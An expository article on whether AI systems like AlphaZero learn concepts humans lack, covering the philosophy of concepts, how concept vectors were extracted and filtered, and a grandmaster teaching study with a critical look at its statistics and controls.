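# Machine-Discovered Concepts That People Lack, and Whether Any Could Be Moral

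## What is a concept, and what is it for people to lack one?

A machine-discovered concept is a way of grouping cases that a computer system learns during training, without anyone programming it in. Many of these concepts match ones that people already have. Some may not, and researchers have begun to search trained systems for them, especially in chess, where game results help show whether a new idea is good. This search is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained systems. It also draws on philosophy, because deciding whether people lack a concept requires some view of what a concept is. It raises the ethical question of whether a machine could form a moral concept that people lack.

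The best-studied examples come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook at the edge of the board (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen to White's back row (Qc1) and starts to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

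People can partly explain the plan behind Qc1. The researchers roughly describe the underlying idea as dynamic manoeuvres that span the whole board, and a strong player can follow the moves afterwards. But the researchers warn that any such label oversimplifies, and they do not fully explain why this position belongs with the others in which AlphaZero's play follows the same internal pattern.

A concept, in a sense that covers both people and machines, is a reusable way of grouping cases that helps its holder judge, predict or act. A chess player who has the concept of a fork (one piece attacking two others at once) can spot, set up and avoid forks in positions they have never seen. Someone who memorised the move Qc1 for one position would not have learned a concept, because what they learned applies only to that position.

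Having a concept does not require having a word for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that we seem to have concepts we cannot readily express in language, and some theorists argue that people often form a new concept first and label it later. A conceptual gap is therefore the absence of the concept itself, and a missing word is poor evidence of one. The linguist Benjamin Whorf argued that the Hopi of North America do not think about time as Europeans do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), Whorf relied on clumsy translations and reasoned in a circle, inferring how the Hopi think from how they talk. The Hopi in fact keep time with calendar strings and sundials.

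### Three kinds of lack

In the mildest case, people lack only a word for something they can describe. English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe it in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* as warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in a social setting. Their other example, the Korean *jeong*, is harder to convey. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI researchers, Kim (2023) explained it as more than liking and less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. Kim added that an outsider would need to learn a great deal about Korean culture to grasp it properly. So a group of people that lacks a word can also partly lack the concept.

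People may also lack a combination of ideas because they have never put the parts together, or have never thought to apply them in a certain kind of situation. Some combinations are trivial, such as the category of things to sell at a garage sale, which a person can assemble on the spot, while others take years to find. Schut and colleagues think that many of AlphaZero's concepts are of this sort, since they often combine chess ideas that grandmasters already know, but in ways that go against the usual principles of play.

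People lack a concept most deeply when they don't draw a distinction at all and can't draw it by combining the concepts they have. Human groups already differ in this way over distinctions that seem obvious to those who draw them. For example, the distinction between cutting and breaking is not universal across cultures, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Supposing that there is a distinction no human group draws goes further, but the idea is at least coherent. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract objects, argues that there can be concepts humans will never acquire, perhaps because of their intellectual limits. Philosophers who take concepts to be mental representations can agree, by saying that some types of representation have never occurred in anyone's mind.

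An argument by the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor implies that people could not learn a missing distinction from a machine that had it. Fodor held that to learn a concept, a learner must form hypotheses about what falls under it and test them. The correct hypothesis has to use that concept, so the learner must already have it. In a 1981 version of the argument, Fodor made an exception for complex concepts, which learners can build from parts, so a machine could still teach people new combinations of concepts they already have. Few have accepted Fodor's conclusion. Critics have explained how a learner can acquire a concept that has no parts, and the psychologist Susan Carey has described in detail how children acquire the concept of natural number in a way that enlarges what they can think.

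In practice, it is hard to tell a combination of existing concepts from a new distinction. Schut and colleagues observe that any description of a concept will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to ideas people already have. A new distinction will therefore look like a combination of old ones once someone describes it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept, though perhaps a long and clumsy one, but argue that people would communicate badly if they had to describe a house each time they wanted to mention one and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it doesn't settle whether a description conveys the concept. The definition of a concept suggests that a better test is whether someone who has only the description can sort new cases correctly.

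### Human concepts, machine concepts and their overlap

The usual picture of these gaps comes from Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In a 2022 conference talk, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises, Kim argued that what people can represent only partly overlaps with what machines can represent. Later papers draw this as two circles, H for humans and M for machines. Schut and colleagues include concepts, knowledge and the capabilities that these make possible in both circles. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only machines have.

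Kim's standard example of M−H is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Kim said in the 2023 talk that Go players may be able to explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. By the definition above, they therefore lack the concept behind the move.

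AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read with good accuracy from its internal numbers. Hewitt and colleagues, however, expect that careful inspection would show differences in most of the concepts that people and machines seem to share. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess network, one that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encode human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers do so with only 50 to 65%. The drop is evidence that the network's later processing departs from human categories, but it does not establish that new concepts have replaced them.

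On a strict reading, M−H contains only missing distinctions, which are groupings that a machine uses and that people cannot build from the concepts they have. A looser reading also includes new combinations, and Schut and colleagues use this one, since they count new connections between existing concepts. A concept that people have but lack a word for is outside M−H on either reading.

Sheer calculation doesn't count as a concept either. A program might find Qc1 simply by looking further ahead than a person can, without using any general idea. Schut and colleagues list three sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. They set aside the first and study the other two.

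H differs from person to person. For example, *jeong* is in Kim's H but missing from that of many English speakers. A concept is machine-only only if no person anywhere has it, which is very hard to check. Chess makes the check easier because players have built up and recorded their knowledge over centuries, and Schut and colleagues use grandmasters' games to estimate what people know.

### Activations and directions

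To say that a machine has a concept, researchers need to identify the concept with something inside the machine. A neural network takes in numbers, which for AlphaZero encode the chess position, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The final layers produce the output, which in AlphaZero is a preference among possible moves and an estimate of how the game will end. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched for concepts has 16,384 activations.

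A list of activations marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. To measure how strongly some activations *z* point along a direction *v*, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_d z_d

Suppose a layer had only three activations and the direction for some concept were (1, 0, 2). A position with activations (3, 5, 1) would score 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. A position with activations (0, 5, 0) would score 0, because its only nonzero activation is multiplied by 0. A direction that represents a concept in this way is called a concept vector.

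Kim and colleagues had earlier used such vectors to look for familiar concepts in networks that classify images. To find "striped", for example, they collected striped pictures, ran them through the network and derived a vector from the activations. They then tested whether the network's classification of a picture as a zebra was sensitive to that vector. People supply the examples, so the method starts from a concept they already have. Schut and colleagues had to find vectors without human labels to reach M−H. They did this by contrasting lines of play that AlphaZero selects with lines it rejects.

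All of this depends on the linear assumption, which is that networks store many concepts as directions. Schut and colleagues call the assumption strong, but note that methods relying on it have recovered a wide range of complex concepts from networks in several fields. They accept that they may miss concepts stored in other forms. Failing to find a direction for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. Finding a direction also proves little by itself, because a space of 16,384 dimensions contains infinitely many, and a learner would gain nothing from one picked at random.

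### Units of knowledge and components of thought

Schut and colleagues deal with that problem by defining a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it is useful for some task. For example, a person who grasps the concept of a beak can identify beaks in birds. "Unit" means that it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed, which they approximate by favouring vectors with few non-zero entries. They also require a concept to be transferable, so that another agent, human or machine, can learn it and do better at the task. This last requirement is the most important because it gives them something to measure.

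Philosophers usually define concepts differently, by their role in thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the building blocks of thoughts, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines them as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. On an influential view, a person who can think that birds fly and that stones sink must also be able to think that birds sink. People can make many useful distinctions without concepts in this sense. For example, English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds of "r" and "l" without any representation of "r" that figures in their deliberate thinking. Similarly, a vector in AlphaZero could be useful, minimal and transferable without playing a part in anything that counts as thought.

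Some philosophers go further and deny that any creature without language has concepts. Donald Davidson argued that to have beliefs, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, and that this understanding comes only from interpreting the speech of others. Many philosophers find the argument unconvincing, partly because of evidence from animals. Birds that hide food keep track of where it is, how soon it will spoil and whether another bird was watching, and the best explanation seems to be that they represent these things. Other philosophers take concepts to be abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them, which makes it easier to attribute concepts to machines.

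In Daniel Dennett's example, it may make perfect sense to say that a chess computer thinks it is good to bring the queen out early, even when we know from its program that it has no representation with that content. A striking move therefore doesn't prove that the program contains a concept. Schut and colleagues partly answer this problem by looking for the concept in AlphaZero's activations and then testing whether others can learn it. Their results can support the claim that AlphaZero has concepts in the broad, working sense, but their method does not address whether it has components of thought.

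### Moral concepts

Moral philosophers divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick. A thin concept, such as wrongness, is mainly evaluative. Calling an act wrong condemns it but conveys little about what happened. A thick concept, such as cruelty, is both descriptive and evaluative. A cruel act is bad in a particular way, which involves suffering and the agent's attitude to it. Väyrynen (2025), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and boorish as further examples.

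People do form new moral concepts, as when women named sexual harassment, and they can lack a moral concept in the same three ways they can lack a chess concept. They might lack only a word for a wrong they can already describe, they might never have combined familiar considerations in a certain way, or they might fail to draw a morally important distinction at all. A thick concept also both describes and evaluates. A machine that grouped actions in a way no person does would have at most the descriptive part, and something more would be needed to make the grouping an evaluation.

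In the 2023 talk, Kim applied the diagram to values and imagined one that people care about and that machines may have learned, but in a form people cannot yet understand. Researchers can test a similar possibility in chess because games have winners and ratings show who plays better, but ethics has no agreed score. The question is whether a trained system could nonetheless form a moral concept that people lack and, if it did, how anyone could recognise it and decide whether to adopt it.

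## How were chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network that evaluates positions and a search procedure that looks ahead. To look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues compared better and worse lines of play from the search and looked for the difference between them in the network's activations.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program that starts with only the rules of the game and a network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are random. The network rates the possible moves by giving each one a probability, and these probabilities are called the policy. It also estimates the game's result as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, called the value. Researchers therefore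 call it a policy-value network.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies, instead of simply playing the move that the policy rates highest. Each pass through the tree favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that the search has rarely tried. During training, the search made 800 passes before each move, and the more often it tried a move, the more likely AlphaZero was to play it.

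The program played both sides of every game. Training then adjusted the weights to move the value closer to the game's result and the policy closer to the move probabilities produced by the search. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to imitate. In the 2017 version, this cycle ran for 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, far more than a person can but far fewer than Stockfish's 70 million or so. The gap suggests that AlphaZero's network had learned a good deal about which moves deserve attention. There would have been less reason to look for new concepts inside AlphaZero if it had won by calculating more than Stockfish.

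### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

Before looking for new concepts, researchers tested whether AlphaZero's network contained human chess concepts. Networks trained on labelled photographs or human writing often contain human concepts, but they could have absorbed them from the data. AlphaZero had no human data to absorb them from. A team that included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reported the tests in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

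The team took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated how far each familiar concept applied to each position. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to graded ones, such as king safety or how freely the pieces can move. Stockfish already contained formulas for many of these, and the team programmed 116 more. For each concept and each layer of the network, they trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. If a probe predicts well on positions it was not fitted to, the layer carries information about the concept in an easily readable form.

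Most probes did badly on the untrained network, but many began to improve sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The team also tried to predict the network's value estimate from the difference in piece counts alone, and the best piece weights settled close to the values that beginners learn. AlphaZero had learned much of ordinary chess knowledge by itself.

Some results suggested that AlphaZero might also have learned concepts outside that knowledge. Probe scores typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something outside the team's list of concepts. The team also broke the activations into components without using human labels, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers. During training, AlphaZero's representation of threats became more like Stockfish's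 at first, then less like it as AlphaZero grew stronger.

A concept found in one AlphaZero network might be missing from another, because different training runs can evidently settle on different preferences. The study also compared four separately trained networks at an early choice in the Ruy Lopez opening, where people consider two replies for Black about equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%.

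Probes show that a network's activations correlate with a concept, but not that the network uses it. They also start from a concept that people already have, as the search for "striped" did. The study ended with the question of whether researchers could "learn something new" from the network.

### Choosing positions and layers

Schut and colleagues first narrowed their search to positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of its policy disagreed about the best move. The versions differed in strength by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, so the stronger one should score about 61% of the points in a match between them.

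A move that only the stronger version finds may depend on a concept AlphaZero learned late. But people may already know that concept, and the Ruy Lopez example suggests that two networks can also disagree when neither move is clearly better.

The researchers also had to choose which layers to search. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then compared the rank of the two sets of activations at each layer. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set. For example, the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the first two. Rank can't exceed the number of positions sampled, so the researchers used more positions than the 16,384 activations in the largest layers.

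| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have the higher rank by about 5% at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and by about 3% at layer 23, which is part of the policy. These differences are unlikely to come from longer or more varied games, which should also raise the rank of the input. The input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. The researchers therefore searched layers 19 and 23 for concepts.

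They describe rank only informally as a stand-in for the number of concepts, and it is a rough one, because a concept can involve several directions and one direction can mix several concepts. A direction that appears in a single unusual position adds as much to the rank as one that matters in every game. Rank also counts directions without comparing them, so the extra 412 at layer 19 don't show which directions are missing from human games or rule out that human games have some of their own. The comparison was a reasonable guide to where to search, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack.

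### Finding a concept vector

For each selected position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and took the line of play that it chose. They compared this with an inferior line from the same search tree, which AlphaZero had rated lower or visited less. Their assumption was that AlphaZero has a reason for its plan, and that a concept behind it will be more strongly present along the chosen line. If *z⁺* stands for the activations in the chosen line, *z⁻* for those in the inferior line and *t* for the position reached after a given number of moves, the concept vector *v* must satisfy

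v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ  for every t

Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reversed the inequality for these plans, since the concept should be weaker along the chosen line. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

Many vectors can satisfy the inequalities. The researchers define a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge, so they looked for the simplest vector, the one with the smallest L1 norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and minimising it tends to make many entries zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so if no small change improves a solution, no large change will either. A computer can therefore reliably find the best vector, even one with thousands of entries.

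A vector of all zeros is a trivial solution to the formula as printed, because it makes both sides of every inequality equal zero and no vector has a smaller norm. A working version has to require the chosen line to score higher by some margin.

Here is a toy example with three activations, a margin of 1 and invented numbers:

| Position in the line | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
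| First | (3, 5, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 4, 0) |
| Second | (4, 2, 4) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, −1, 3) |

With the first position alone, the best vector would be (0, 0.25, 0). The second activation differs most between the lines, so a small weight on it is enough to reach the margin (4 × 0.25 = 1). But in the second position, this vector gives the chosen line the lower score, because 0.25 × −1 = −0.25. The best vector for both positions is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line a lead of exactly 1 in each. The vector (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) also satisfies both conditions, but it has a larger norm (0.6 instead of 0.5) and uses all three activations. The method would therefore select the first activation, the only one that is higher along the chosen line in both positions.

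The example also shows why one comparison is not enough, since a good line may differ from a bad one in ways that have nothing to do with why it is good. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, ran into this problem when they asked language models to explain a chess engine's moves. One explanation, that Black has a pawn on the square d6, correctly separated the good positions from the bad ones. But Black also had a pawn on d6 in a very similar position where the advantage had disappeared, so the pawn could not be the reason for the advantage.

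Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing the chosen line with several inferior lines that branch off at different points. Each comparison adds inequalities, which rule out more vectors. They also hoped the extra comparisons would make a single vector less likely to mix unrelated concepts. They stopped branching five positions before the end of the line so that every comparison had some depth.

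No one knows in advance what the vector for a new concept should look like, so the researchers first tested the method on familiar concepts, where they could check the results against positions labelled by humans. They report that it found high-quality vectors from relatively little data. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also covers amplification, in which researchers strengthen a concept by adding its vector to the activations, then look for an effect on the network's play. This can provide better evidence than a probe because it tests whether a direction influences the network, not just whether it correlates with something. Success with familiar concepts is a reason to trust the method in general, but it does not confirm that any particular unlabelled vector represents a concept.

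The search is also limited to directions, and it looks for one concept behind each plan, although a good plan may serve several purposes. If two concepts always appear together in the chosen line, the inequalities cannot separate them. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use on language models, instead break activations into many features at once.

Lomasov and colleagues point out that the search also used only standard chess positions. They studied a grandmaster-level network other than AlphaZero and found that it drops close to amateur strength in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. This shows that apparent chess knowledge can depend heavily on familiar arrangements of pieces.

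### The teachability filter

The search produced many vectors, some of which represented known concepts or applied to only one position. To select useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each could help another program learn. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector again satisfies the inequalities between AlphaZero's chosen line and an inferior one. They randomly split these into training and test sets.

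The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that was competent at chess but did not seem to have the concept. To choose it, the researchers measured how often earlier versions picked the same top move as the final version in the concept's prototypes, and took the latest one that did so less than 20% of the time. They then trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on the training prototypes, and measured how often the two agreed on prototypes not used in training.

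Any student would probably improve by copying a much stronger player's moves on any positions, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on new examples of that concept than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

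The students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. This is evidence that the prototypes are useful, but it makes it harder to tell what the students learned. They may have learned the specific concept, or the prototypes may have been better general chess training.

The student in the published learning curves was also very weak. It was AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations, and in the earlier study Kramnik judged that a version at that stage had only a crude understanding of what the pieces are worth. An idea could help such a player without being near the limits of human knowledge.

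This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. It therefore discarded nearly all the vectors that satisfied the original inequalities before anyone considered whether they were new. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it should not be read as the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn.

### The novelty filter

To measure novelty, the researchers asked whether a concept vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. They took the activations that AlphaZero's network produces for each set of games and reduced each set to a list of basis vectors, which are independent directions from which the activations can be rebuilt. They then tried to reconstruct the concept vector from a number *k* of the human-game basis vectors, and again from the same number of AlphaZero-game ones. The novelty score is the difference between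 the two errors:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

In another invented example, suppose a concept vector is (3, 4) and *k* is 1. If the first human-game direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 4² = 16. If the first AlphaZero-game direction is (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 4), with a squared error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7, so AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept more accurately.

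The researchers compared the same number of basis vectors, *k*, from each set of games, because AlphaZero's games have the higher rank and would otherwise have had an advantage. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

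A concept passes the novelty filter only if AlphaZero's games reconstruct it with less error than human games do for every *k*. The filter sets no minimum size for the difference, so a concept can pass even if human games reconstruct it almost as well. A positive score therefore means that the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games, not that it is absent from human ones.

The larger problem is that both sets of basis vectors come from AlphaZero's own network. The filter compares how that network represents two collections of games, so it doesn't directly measure what people understand about chess. An idea could look new because grandmasters understand it but rarely get the chance to use it. The filter could also reject a concept that people lack, if their games reach positions that the network represents using that concept's direction. A high novelty score is therefore a reason to test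 a concept on people, but it can't replace the test.

### Vectors without descriptions

Each concept that passed both filters consisted of a vector and a set of prototypes, with no name or written description. To get some idea of what the vectors represented, Schut and colleagues built a graph linking the discovered concepts to familiar ones, based on how strongly they are related and how often they occur together. One concept was linked to space (how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing material. Such links suggest what a concept involves, but a player could not work out the right move from them.

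Press and Golubev instead start with descriptions. A language model proposes a chess idea as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any position. Their method keeps the idea if it is true noticeably more often in winning positions than in losing ones and does not largely repeat one already kept. A person can read every resulting idea, such as one that identifies positions in which the opponent's pieces are tied to passive defence.

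So far, these readable ideas explain only part of what makes a move good. Press and Golubev tested them on new positions, including some that closely resembled the good ones but had lost the advantage. Ideas from the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 29.6% on average, compared with 3.1% when the same model explained moves without the method. The score measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses it. The method can also find only ideas that a language model can express in code, which may exclude the kind of concept Schut and colleagues were looking for.

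Schut and colleagues could therefore search more widely, but they had no explanation to give a learner. They presented the surviving concepts to four grandmasters as chess puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions.

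## Did grandmasters learn concepts that were new?

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world championship titles and are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose players this strong because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human chess knowledge could learn something beyond it. The earlier filters had used only AlphaZero's own networks, so this was the first test on people.

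### Three phases and the scores

In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and summarised their thinking. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, so the players had to work out each idea from four solved examples. Each player studied a different set of concepts, and the four sets contained 13 concepts in total.

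An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues did not say which score belongs to which player. Their preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which implies 7 of 16 puzzles. The published version lists 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits a total of 16. Either way, this player solved only one more puzzle than before.

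Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, which estimates how much the average would vary by chance if they repeated the study. But 0.12 is too small to fit the other results. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the least varied pattern possible is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. Even that pattern gives a standard error of about 0.32.

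The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of the seven that the published figures imply. A gain of that size would still be unlikely to arise by luck if the results for the 13 concepts were independent, but they come from only four people. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

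The clearest example of a concept that a grandmaster partly learned begins with a phase 1 puzzle in which the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5 (9.Bg5), where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

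This small difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, which brings the king close to that pawn. The players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White takes the knight instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

White has given up a queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth about six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7. White gains nothing else immediately and goes on developing pieces, which makes the idea harder to find than a sacrifice that leads straight to checkmate.

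In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move (21.Qd2). In one continuation, it later gives up the pawn in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster missed the ideas in both puzzles and, after seeing the solution, called the pawn advance "not natural". Their score on the concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term or preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves. The researchers admit that it is not clear exactly what the two examples have in common, or why AlphaZero's network treats them as one concept. A player who solved two new puzzles may have learned what unites them, or something more general about AlphaZero's play.

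The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. In one example of the concept, AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4 on move 33, and in another it advances one to a4, on the other side of the board, on move 18. Pawn moves like these are very common, so a learner has to work out what purpose these two share. Four examples may have been too few for that, or the vector may not correspond to any single idea a person could use.

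### Practice, priming and AlphaZero's answers

Neither version of the study has a control group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers used a control when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters. They could have shown some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or tested each player on concepts that only the others had studied. If scores had risen just as much in those cases, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero or the puzzles in general, not the particular concepts.

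Schut and colleagues accept that the examples may have primed players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They reply that grandmasters look for such moves all the time, so priming should affect them less than weaker players. This is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection, because by the end of phase 2 the players had also learned that the natural move in these puzzles was often not the answer. Even a world champion could use that information in phase 3. The researchers also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easier puzzle could turn an unchanged score into a gain.

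Another problem with the scoring is that players could improve just by getting better at predicting AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its moves are usually good evidence of what is best. But some positions have more than one good move, and the researchers point out that AlphaZero and people play with different aims. AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while a person may prefer a move that causes difficulties for an opponent who is tired or short of time. A separate engine could have checked whether the players' phase 3 moves were better than their phase 1 moves, regardless of whether they matched AlphaZero's.

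*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of whether someone understands a machine's concept. The person would predict whether the concept is present in each new position, and researchers would compare the predictions with the machine's. This would separate recognising a concept from finding the best move, which also requires calculation. A grandmaster who recognised the bishop concept but miscalculated the queen sacrifice would do well on this test and badly on the one Schut and colleagues used.

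### Missing concepts or shallower calculation

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an analysis on the chess website Lichess, doubts that the grandmasters lacked any concepts. It argues that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they don't foresee something important a few moves ahead. Weighing several ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. On this view, the grandmasters missed some of AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than it does.

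The bishop move supports this argument. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that strong players already know it can be useful to provoke a weakening pawn move. The Lichess analysis also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights and prepare to push a pawn to f5, with a good position. That push is less effective once Black has a pawn on h6. A grandmaster could therefore justify the bishop move without seeing the queen sacrifice, although the sacrifice is a large part of why the move is so strong.

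However, poor calculation cannot easily explain an improvement between phases, because studying a dozen solutions would not make a grandmaster calculate noticeably faster or deeper. If the gain is real and more than priming, the players probably learned which moves deserved calculation. Choosing what to calculate is one of the main uses of a concept in chess, so the two explanations overlap. Researchers could separate them by giving players the critical line and asking them to judge the final position. A player who judged it correctly but had never considered the first move would have lacked an idea of where to look.

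Schut and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind. They suggest that people learn fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies ideas more flexibly. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If they are right, the grandmasters had the relevant ideas but weighted them differently from AlphaZero.

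The researchers accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, because almost any complex idea in chess is related to a familiar one, such as sacrificing material. They argue that an idea can still be new if it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces and comes with its own considerations. The grandmasters called some moves "something new" and one idea hard to spot even after they had seen AlphaZero's solution, but they could follow the plans and found them clever. Their comments are evidence of new combinations of familiar ideas. The study gives little reason to think that AlphaZero draws a distinction the grandmasters could not have built from concepts they already had.

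### An experiment with a control group

No one appears to have published an exact replication of the grandmaster study as of late 2026. Outside researchers would find one difficult, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. The closest extension, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler task and far more participants to test whether people could learn a strategy from a machine, describe it and pass it on.

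The 1,155 participants moved through networks of linked nodes. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points, and participants had ten moves to score as many points as possible. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because the losing moves led to the links worth 400. The researchers expected people to miss this strategy because people tend to avoid immediate losses. A learning program found it in less than five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

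The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first-generation players were machines. All the other players were human. People in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. They watched and copied that player's moves, then tried the same network themselves. Afterwards, they solved other networks as a demonstration for the next generation. No network appeared twice, so they had to learn a general strategy.

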